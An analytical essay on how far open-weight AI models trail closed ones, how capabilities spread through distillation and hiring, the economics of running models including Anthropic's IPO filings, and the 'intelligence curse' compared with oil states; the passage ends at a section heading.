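Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about two months to ten, and they rest on different tests. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on the Intelligence Index, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) uses Epoch AI's separate index of hacking tests.

| Measure | Gap in months |
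|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Nine public benchmarks, spring 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks, spring 2026 | 8–10 |
| AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| yaroslavvb, best open models of spring 2026 | 2.2–3.4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, coding and computer tasks, 2026 | 4.8–6 |
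| Raschka, five releases from July 2024 to December 2026 | 2–6 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, had 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had 153.5. If the scores are compared directly, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it was about five months behind. But scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by more than chance would explain. If there were no clear difference by that test between Kimi K2.6 and any closed model released before February 2026, the gap would be two and a half months. Averaged over all days from January to May, Epoch AI's estimate of the gap is four months under its own rule and six under the strict one.

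The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka's figures are for the day an open model is released, when its lag is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model came out in those 29 days. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the long waits between releases.

The widest difference is between public and private benchmarks. Developers can download a public benchmark's questions and train on similar ones, or accidentally on the questions themselves, which they can't do when the questions are secret. If that explains the difference, the private figure of 8 to 10 months is closer to the truth, and the gap in ordinary work could be larger still. But part of the difference may come from how the tests are run. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other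 companies' servers, and a faulty set-up there could lower the scores.

Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still use Fable for their own work, partly because the software Anthropic provides around it is better.

Researchers disagree on whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras. Open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released it. They needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview's scores on a harder set of tests, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first good coding agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves in each era, but three eras are weak evidence for a trend. On both the private and public benchmarks in the table, the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.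 Lambert, who builds open models, thinks the gap has held steady and expects the best open models to stay six to nine months behind.

The halving idea can lead people to extend a falling trend to zero. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted that an open model would be at the frontier on that exact date, but Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind that day.

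Every figure in the table is probably too low, because the figures compare only models that the public can use. Labs finish training a model long before they release it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished GPT-4 218 days before its release, and Anthropic probably had a model of its newest generation for 114 days before the public could use one. Labs never release some models, and Epoch AI can't score those. Open developers also hold their models back, but usually for less time. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after it began selling access.

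The length of the gap matters most for hacking, because defenders need the time to repair their software. AISI measured open-weight models as 6 to 10 months behind closed ones through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

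AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Anthropic had given that model only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks unaided. By September, Fasano and colleagues had found similar abilities in GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, so the defenders' head start had lasted about five months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI then showed GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

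### How abilities get out

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and sells the result, and the others work out what it did and copy it. Often the others only need to read about the advance, as they did with Google's Transformer. DeepSeek published the design of its V3 model, and Moonshot based Kimi K2 closely on it. Lambert thinks this open exchange among Chinese labs is an advantage that American companies can't easily match.

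Researchers also spread ideas when they change employers. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and in 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, some for very high pay. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Even without taking any documents, an engineer who remembers which of ten approaches worked saves the new employer from testing the other nine.

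Distillation is the channel that worries American labs most. Suppose a developer writes a million difficult questions and pays for a closed model's answers, which average 4,000 tokens each. That makes 4 billion tokens, about enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. At $10 per million tokens, the price of several strong models in autumn 2026, the answers cost $40,000. The developer then trains its own model to predict each answer token by token. This avoids the many failed attempts that reinforcement learning would need.

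Distillation has limits. American labs now show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so anyone copying the model misses many of the intermediate steps. Lambert adds that distillation is becoming less useful as models learn more from practising tasks than from imitating a better model.

Theft is rarer, or at least people rarely discover it. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. The best-known loss of a whole model happened in 2023, when Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers and someone posted them on a public forum within about a week.

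### Attempts to slow the spread in 2026

Companies have mostly tried to stop distillation. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even at 250 tokens each, those exchanges would contain 4 billion tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI have since become better at spotting fraudulent accounts, which is one reason Z.ai's next flagship model is late.

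The American government has done less about open weights than about chips. According to Mozilla, officials considered banning open-weight models in summer 2026 but decided against it. The White House's voluntary scheme for checking frontier models for hacking risks reportedly covers only closed models, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. The open model with the strongest hacking abilities comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, so an American ban would not have stopped its release.

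China may end up with more control over its AI exports. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get a simpler licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

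The exemption reflects the fact that Beijing can't control a file that millions of people may already have. The licence for new releases could matter more, because an official could delay the next Kimi or Qwen. That would give China some leverage as an exporter, but much less than an oil state has. A factory in Brazil that runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep the model and miss only the improvements, which it could probably get from another supplier within a few months.

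### Who uses the models

Chinese open-weight models are popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. Mozilla found that eight of the service's ten most-used models had open weights in August 2026, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. OpenRouter's customers care about price and switch models easily, and the figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

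Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were ahead everywhere except Western Europe and South America, but they were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. Asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named the cost of computing, 26% security or legal compliance, and 17% the quality of the models. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so its evidence about the difficulties is more believable.

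The countries that build the best AI models don't have the highest rates of AI use. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th with 28%, and China had about 16%. The Chinese figure is probably too low, since Microsoft's data come mainly from its own products. A Chinese government survey counted 515 million users in June 2025, more than a third of the population.

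Microsoft also estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, all places where the main American services are blocked or hard to get. Most of these users use DeepSeek's free app rather than downloading its weights. Lambert expects most people outside the richest countries to use either free apps like ChatGPT or open-weight models, and governments that want their own AI industry to start from open weights because they have no other way to build one.

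### Ding's case for wide adoption

If abilities spread within months, being first may matter less than being good at using what everyone has. Jeffrey Ding, whose formula for strategic goods appeared earlier, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks the technologies that matter most, such as electricity and computers, raise productivity slowly across the whole economy, over decades. In his view, the country that spreads them furthest through its economy gains the most, even if another invented them or makes the best versions. Many historians instead explain a great power's rise by its lead in a new industry, which brings large profits until others catch up.

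In the late nineteenth century Germany had the best chemical industry, and its universities trained the best scientists. But Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could bring machine tools and standard parts into every kind of factory. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. It didn't, partly because American companies outside the electronics industry took up computers more widely.

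Open weights remove one barrier to this kind of adoption, the price of access to a good model. Organizations still need engineers who can fit a model into a hospital's records or a factory's ordering system, and Mozilla's results suggest that many projects stop at this stage. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. If that is still true, China's free models could help countries with strong engineering schools more than they help China.

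The usage figures are only weak evidence for or against Ding's argument, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, while Ding is interested in whether firms reorganise their work. AI may also differ from his cases by speeding up the research that produces better AI. Germany's lead in chemicals did not make German chemists discover new compounds twice as fast.

### When a few months could be decisive

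If a leading lab's models improve by one unit of ability a month and an open developer reaches each level four months later, the leader is always four units ahead. If AI tools then double the leader's pace, and the follower also doubles its pace once it reaches the same level, the follower is still four months behind, but the leader is now eight units ahead. If the pace doubles again, the gap becomes 16 units. The gap in ability can therefore grow while the gap in months stays the same. yaroslavvb makes a related point about GLM-5.2, which matched a model only 3.4 months old but scored nine points below the best closed model.

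The follower may also take longer to copy the leader. A lab that uses AI to do research needs chips to run it, so American chip controls would hurt Chinese labs more in this scenario than they do now. The leader could also keep its best model for internal use, so that followers couldn't distil it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs may be able to train continuously on feedback from their users, which developers don't get when people download their models.

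The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

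The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so it may not apply to messier work. METR also studied only Anthropic and did not examine whether competitors were falling behind.

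If Anthropic made two years of progress in the year to October 2026, an open developer that began four months behind and continued at the old pace would have ended the year about eight months behind. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro two months behind at release, so on public benchmarks the followers have sped up too, by copying, by using AI in their own research, or both. The gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks fits a widening lead better, but those results come from the spring, before most of the year's releases.

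Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing for another year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

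Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the reason is sincere, part of its lead consists of ideas that a competitor could use after reading a few pages.

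## The price of running models and who earns from it

If an open-weight model can match each closed one within months, models could become commodities. Sellers would cut prices to the cost of producing a token, and the companies that had paid for training would earn no rent. Owners of models would then be much worse off than owners of oil wells. So far this has happened to models with last year's abilities but not to the newest ones. Sellers of the newest models charge well above the cost of running them, but pass most of the money on to the owners of chips.

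### What a million tokens cost to produce

Most of the cost of running a model is chip time, so a rough estimate needs only two numbers:

cost per million tokens = (hourly price of the chip ÷ tokens per hour) × 1,000,000

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. If the chip produces 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour, a million tokens cost about $1.31. The 500 is only an illustration, and the real rate varies enormously with how a company runs the chip.

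To generate a new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times a second and give a single customer at most 48 tokens a second. But with batching, the chip computes the next token for several customers in one pass through the weights. It can do this for ten customers almost as quickly as for one, which brings the total close to 500 tokens a second. Batching is limited because each customer's conversation also takes up memory, and too many customers slow down everyone's replies.

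Batching also needs a steady supply of customers. A chip that is busy for 40% of the day costs as much to rent as one that is always busy. Large models cost more to run because their weights don't fit on one chip, so the company has to rent several to produce a single stream of text.

| Use of an H100 at $2.35 an hour | Tokens a second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ten customers at once, always busy | 500 | $1.31 |
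| Ten customers at once, busy 40% of the time | 200 on average | $3.26 |
| Eight chips sharing one large model, 500 tokens a second between them | 62.5 | $10.44 |
| One customer at a time | 48 | $13.60 |

Developers have found ways to make large models cheaper to run. The most important is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, an economic study of token prices, notes that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold. The other weights still have to be kept in memory because the next token may use them.

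The cost of a reply depends as much on its length as on the price of a token. At $1.31 per million tokens, a 500-token reply costs less than a tenth of a cent. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, the reply costs 2.7 cents, or 41 times as much. An agent on a long task may do this hundreds of times.

A model with free weights still costs money to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up at least 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company needs at least 18 H100s just to hold the model. They cost about $42 an hour, or $31,000 a month, whether or not anyone uses them. If the company's staff use 100 million tokens a month, each million costs $309. Buying the same tokens from a strong closed model at $10 per million would cost $1,000. Running K3 privately would become cheaper only above about 3 billion tokens a month, which is nearly 1,200 tokens a second around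 the clock.

Some companies will run open-weight models themselves, to keep their data private or avoid depending on a supplier. Most will use them through a cloud service that shares its chips among thousands of customers, and the service has to charge for those chips.

### Cheaper answers and a dearer frontier

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured how the price of using AI changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It compared the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark, calculated by multiplying the tokens the model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score on hard science questions and contest maths fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The result for fixing software bugs was similar but came from only 19 models.

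Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on a set of reasoning puzzles.

Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the best model one January does a job for $10. If the price of a given level of quality falls fivefold in a year while the cost of the frontier triples, then a year later a customer who is happy with the old quality will pay $2 for the same job, and one who always wants the best model will pay $30. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on the science questions came with higher spending on answers.

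They also tried to find out why prices fell. Anyone with chips can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the chips and fall mostly because technology improves. After accounting for cheaper hardware, they estimated the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year. The prices of closed models fell slightly faster than those of open ones, which suggests that competition was also reducing closed labs' profit margins. This supports the commodity forecast, but the effect was small compared with the technical gains.

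Epoch AI had earlier published a much wider range. Across six benchmarks, it found that the price of matching a given model had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the model and the benchmark. Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 12 cents in December 2024. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year, while the trend line Epoch AI fitted to all the prices in between falls about 40-fold a year.

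The fastest price falls were measured over short periods. Matching GPT-4o on those same questions cost $7.50 in May 2024 and 12 cents seven months later, a fall of roughly 900-fold a year on a fitted trend line. No price in Epoch AI's data has fallen that fast for a full year, and Epoch AI doubted that the fastest drops would last. Its figures are also prices per token, so they miss the extra tokens that a reasoning model uses. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as one reason their own estimate is lower. They also left out the period before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark. Small models may also look better on public benchmarks than they are. For estimating a bill, a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year is the more useful figure.

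How fast the price falls depends on what the customer wants done. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest scores, where models were already cheap, fell only 1.7-fold.

Du reached a related result by sorting models into price bands. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest band and every 1.55 years in the middle one, while flagship models showed almost no steady decline. The flagship result is partly due to the method. Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends in), so a flagship whose price falls to $4 drops out of the group, and the average price of those that remain can hardly fall.

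### Whether long reasoning is a lasting burden

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that running models will stay expensive because of how they now improve. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for chip time with every answer. Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers benefit only if somebody pays for them.

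He also thinks reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to improve a model. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of scores on a maths contest. Giving the model about 100 times as much compute when answering raised its score from around 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. By that measure, it would take four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times the compute, to match the gain from 100 times as much compute when answering.

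In a reply published by Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that new abilities often need long outputs and are costly at first, but he doesn't think they stay costly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

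Denain imagines an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the fastest rate he considers likely, the job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Developers can cut costs by distilling big models into smaller ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips. Denain points out that Ord's cost estimates for long tasks leave out this later fall because they used only models that were the best available when they came out.

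Denain mostly argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis and covered a few early models. Another team has since got more than twice the improvement from the same increase in reinforcement learning by changing the algorithm, though at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it was a small part of the training budget.

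Denain admits that very small models may never be good agents, however well they are distilled, and that distilled models seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work. If so, benchmarks exaggerate how fast the cost of real work is falling.

Denain is more convincing about any particular task. Ord's worry still applies to customers who always want the newest ability, because some ability will always be in its first, expensive year. Whether model makers earn anything above cost then depends on how much those customers are willing to pay.

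### Anthropic's margin

The best evidence on who earns from running models comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts when it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers. That is a gross margin of about 85%, a figure also given in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo), compared with about 75% for Nvidia.

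Anthropic is clearly selling above cost, although its margin had only recently grown. Serving costs had risen 135% in a year while revenue had grown 14-fold, so a year earlier Anthropic had kept only about 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs.

The gross margin leaves out most of what Anthropic spends on compute, because the company also needs chips to train new models and run experiments. The table gives Anthropic's 2026 results in billions of dollars. The second-quarter compute figure comes from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and the third-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), a Chinese business report by Yicai. The first-quarter figures are the totals minus the later quarters.

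| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research in the first half, but in these figures all its compute came to about $9 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including salaries.

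Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute. It attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations and to $5 billion of compute rented under short-term deals, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic didn't say how much more, but if the short-term compute cost only 13% more than it would have under long contracts, the extra spending would equal the whole loss. In a shortage, then, some of what customers pay for a good model goes to whoever has spare chips at short notice.

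*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's profit, excluding donations and the shares it gives employees, fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) had forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Profit fell short of that forecast under normal accounting rules but exceeded it by Anthropic's adjusted measure, which comes to about $2.5 billion.

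Whether the 85% is rent depends on which costs it has to cover. Once a model exists, Anthropic would keep selling it even at a much lower price, since any price above the cost of serving it is better than no sale. In that sense, most of the price is rent. The economist Alfred Marshall called this kind of income a quasi-rent, which resembles rent while competitors lack the equipment to supply the same thing and shrinks as they get it. If Anthropic stopped its research, it would be extremely profitable for perhaps a few quarters, until open-weight models and other labs caught up and customers moved to them. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, could stop exploring for oil and still sell from its existing fields for decades.

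The lab therefore has to keep spending its quasi-rent on the next model. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, about 3% of what it would otherwise have been. That is small compared with a fivefold annual fall in the price of a given ability. The main reason is probably that customers kept moving to better models instead of paying less for old ones. More cuts may follow. On the day Anthropic first filed, OpenAI halved the price of a new model, according to another Yicai report.

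### Who gets paid

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Yicai reports that about $214 billion of this is in contracts that can still fall through, for instance if a partner can't raise the money to build. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

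The timing of the payments matters more than the total. About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, so these contracts alone would use up all of its revenue if sales stopped growing. About $378 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of $200 billion a year, about three times the current rate. That is quite possible for a company whose sales grew 47% in its latest quarter, but an oil state that sold its output for more than $20 a barrel never had to grow to cover its costs.

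Much of the money is owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owed them at least $269 billion for compute when it first filed for its IPO. Google's share has since risen to about $121 billion. The three companies also resell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, so they earn when Anthropic does well. Tully reports that about 70% of Anthropic's largest contracts, by value, are non-cancellable, so it would owe them most of the money even if it did badly, though it might not be able to pay.

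Anthropic has bought very little equipment. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the first half with $321 billion of leases that had yet to begin. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. It now plans to buy some of its own chips and put them in data centres that other firms run. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, so Anthropic would avoid paying the cloud firms' profit on them, but it would bear the loss if the chips went out of date faster than it expected.

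Less is known about OpenAI, which hasn't published its accounts. Augment Pulse, a newsletter whose publisher owns a stake in Anthropic, cites The Information's estimate that OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $1 billion more than Anthropic's. Brookhart and colleagues describe OpenAI as burning money, and put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at about $100 billion in July. Investors have become more cautious about both companies. According to Yicai, which cites market talk, OpenAI cut the target for its next fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, and some investors were valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion they had expected.

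The commodity forecast is much more accurate for sellers of open models. If one company charges a lot to run Kimi K3, another can download the same file and charge less. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models had the top scores. A company that hosts open models earns a margin, much as a refinery does, if it has cheaper chips, cheaper power or fuller batches than its rivals. The model's developer earns only what it can charge for its own service, including in the weeks before it releases the weights.

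Open models also limit what closed labs can charge. In late 2024, o1 cost $15 per million input tokens. In January 2025, DeepSeek offered R1, which was about as good, for 55 cents. Du concludes that the extra charge for reasoning came from market power, because nobody could offer such a model at 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was covering its costs at that price, which it may not have been, and that o1 was as cheap to run as R1. Even so, OpenAI could not keep charging that much while a similar model sold for 4% of the price, and its later reasoning models were much cheaper.

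### How easily customers leave

Commodity pricing also depends on whether customers will switch suppliers. This is easy for software developers. Someone using a service such as OpenRouter can switch by editing one line of code. Tokens can't be stored or resold, as Du notes, so a customer who leaves has no stockpile to lose. Switching is more work for a large company, which has to test the new model on its own work, rewrite instructions tuned to the old one, and get its lawyers and security staff to approve another supplier.

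Customers moved between suppliers in large numbers between 2023 and 2026. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% in three years, and that DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. On Du's figures, the score for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. That is still far more concentrated than a true commodity market, but OpenAI's early lead clearly didn't lock its customers in.

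Anthropic benefited from this. The number of its business customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers from a year earlier, including any that had left, were spending about nine times as much in total. But these figures come from a boom, when customers wanted much more AI, and are weak evidence of what customers would do if a rival had a clearly better model for six months.

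Autumn 2026 provided a weak version of that test. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company had been through a difficult period because users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he adds that summer may simply be a slow season. Revenue still grew by more than $5 billion in three months. Unhappy customers seem to have added less spending, and few can have left altogether.

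About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases from Anthropic, less than its revenue for a single quarter. The company has been offering cheaper tokens to customers that agree to minimum spending over several years. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI to an early focus on business customers, and warns that the lead "could be fleeting".

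Software built around a model may do more to keep customers than the model itself. A company that has used Anthropic's coding agent for a year has connected the agent to its code, tests and permissions, and would have to repeat that work to switch to another. But switching would take only weeks or months, and rival agents can now do much of the work.

### Capacity to run agents

Copying a model is free, but running the copies takes chips. Suppose an agent produces 50 tokens a second. A chip that produces 500 can run ten agents, at about 24 cents an hour each. A lab with a million such chips can run ten million agents at once, while a competitor with the same weights and 100,000 chips can run only one million. If agents come to do a large share of office work or research, this tenfold difference could matter more than a difference of a few points on a benchmark.

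Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting all the chips sold to date. Newer chips accounted for most of the growth, which Epoch AI expects to slow. If the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues found came on top of this, the world's chips could do about 14 times as many tasks of a fixed difficulty as a year before. But demand grew at least as fast, so Anthropic had to pay extra for chips in the summer of 2026. Its revenue rose 12-fold over the year.

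Long-term supply contracts are therefore worth more than they seem. A lab that reserved capacity in 2025 can serve customers whom a rival has to turn away, as Moonshot had to after launching Kimi K3, and it pays less per chip than a lab that buys at the last minute. The contracts become a burden if the shortage ends. If rents fell from $2.35 an hour by a quarter each year, the rate at which they fell between late 2023 and late 2025, a lab with a five-year lease at $2.35 would be paying more than twice the market rate after three years.

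A lab can also use spare capacity on its own research, which may make its lead self-reinforcing. It spends revenue from today's model on chips, uses some of them to run AI agents that help build the next model, and sells that model for more. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this loop the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve the loop. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover its commitments for about two years without any income.

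Google may be better placed than Anthropic to earn money from running models. It designs its own chips, runs one of the largest clouds and has its own frontier models, and in June it announced plans to raise $80 billion to build more data centres. Google gains any customers who leave Anthropic for Gemini. If they stay, Anthropic will need the $121 billion of computing capacity it has promised to buy from Google.

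## The "intelligence curse" and the evidence on oil states

The "intelligence curse" is the forecast that governments and companies will earn their money from AI, no longer need workers, and stop investing in them. Most of the money from AI now goes to a few companies and their suppliers, and governments still get most of their revenue from taxes from people who work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made the forecast in *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), a series of online essays named after the resource curse. Their case rests partly on how oil has affected the countries that own it, which scholars have disputed for thirty years.

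### How oil income can harm a country

A government that depends on income tax has to find out what people earn, persuade most of them to pay, and help them stay productive enough to be worth taxing. In return, taxpayers can ask for schools, courts and a say in how the government spends the money. A ruler who sells oil through a state company can avoid most of this. He can lower taxes, which removes one reason to protest, and use the remaining oil income to pay his supporters and police. Political scientists call a country funded this way a rentier state.

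Oil can also damage the rest of the economy through "Dutch disease", named after the trouble Dutch manufacturers had once the Netherlands began exporting natural gas in the 1960s. Foreigners need the local currency to pay for the gas, so the currency rises. Suppose a Dutch machine costs 3,600 guilders. At 3.6 guilders to the dollar, an American pays $1,000 for it. If gas exports push the guilder up to 3 to the dollar, the same machine costs $1,200, and the American may buy a German one instead. The gas industry also bids up wages and draws workers and investment away from factories. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, raises the question of how much factories learn by making things. A country that stops making them loses that learning, so whether the harm lasts depends partly on the answer.

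Oil rents can also cause violence. Whoever captures an oil field can sell its output with the help of a few foreign engineers, so the field is worth fighting for and its revenue can fund the fighting. A rebel army gains much less by capturing a city whose wealth comes from skilled workers, such as accountants, because they can leave.

### Whether resource-rich countries grow more slowly

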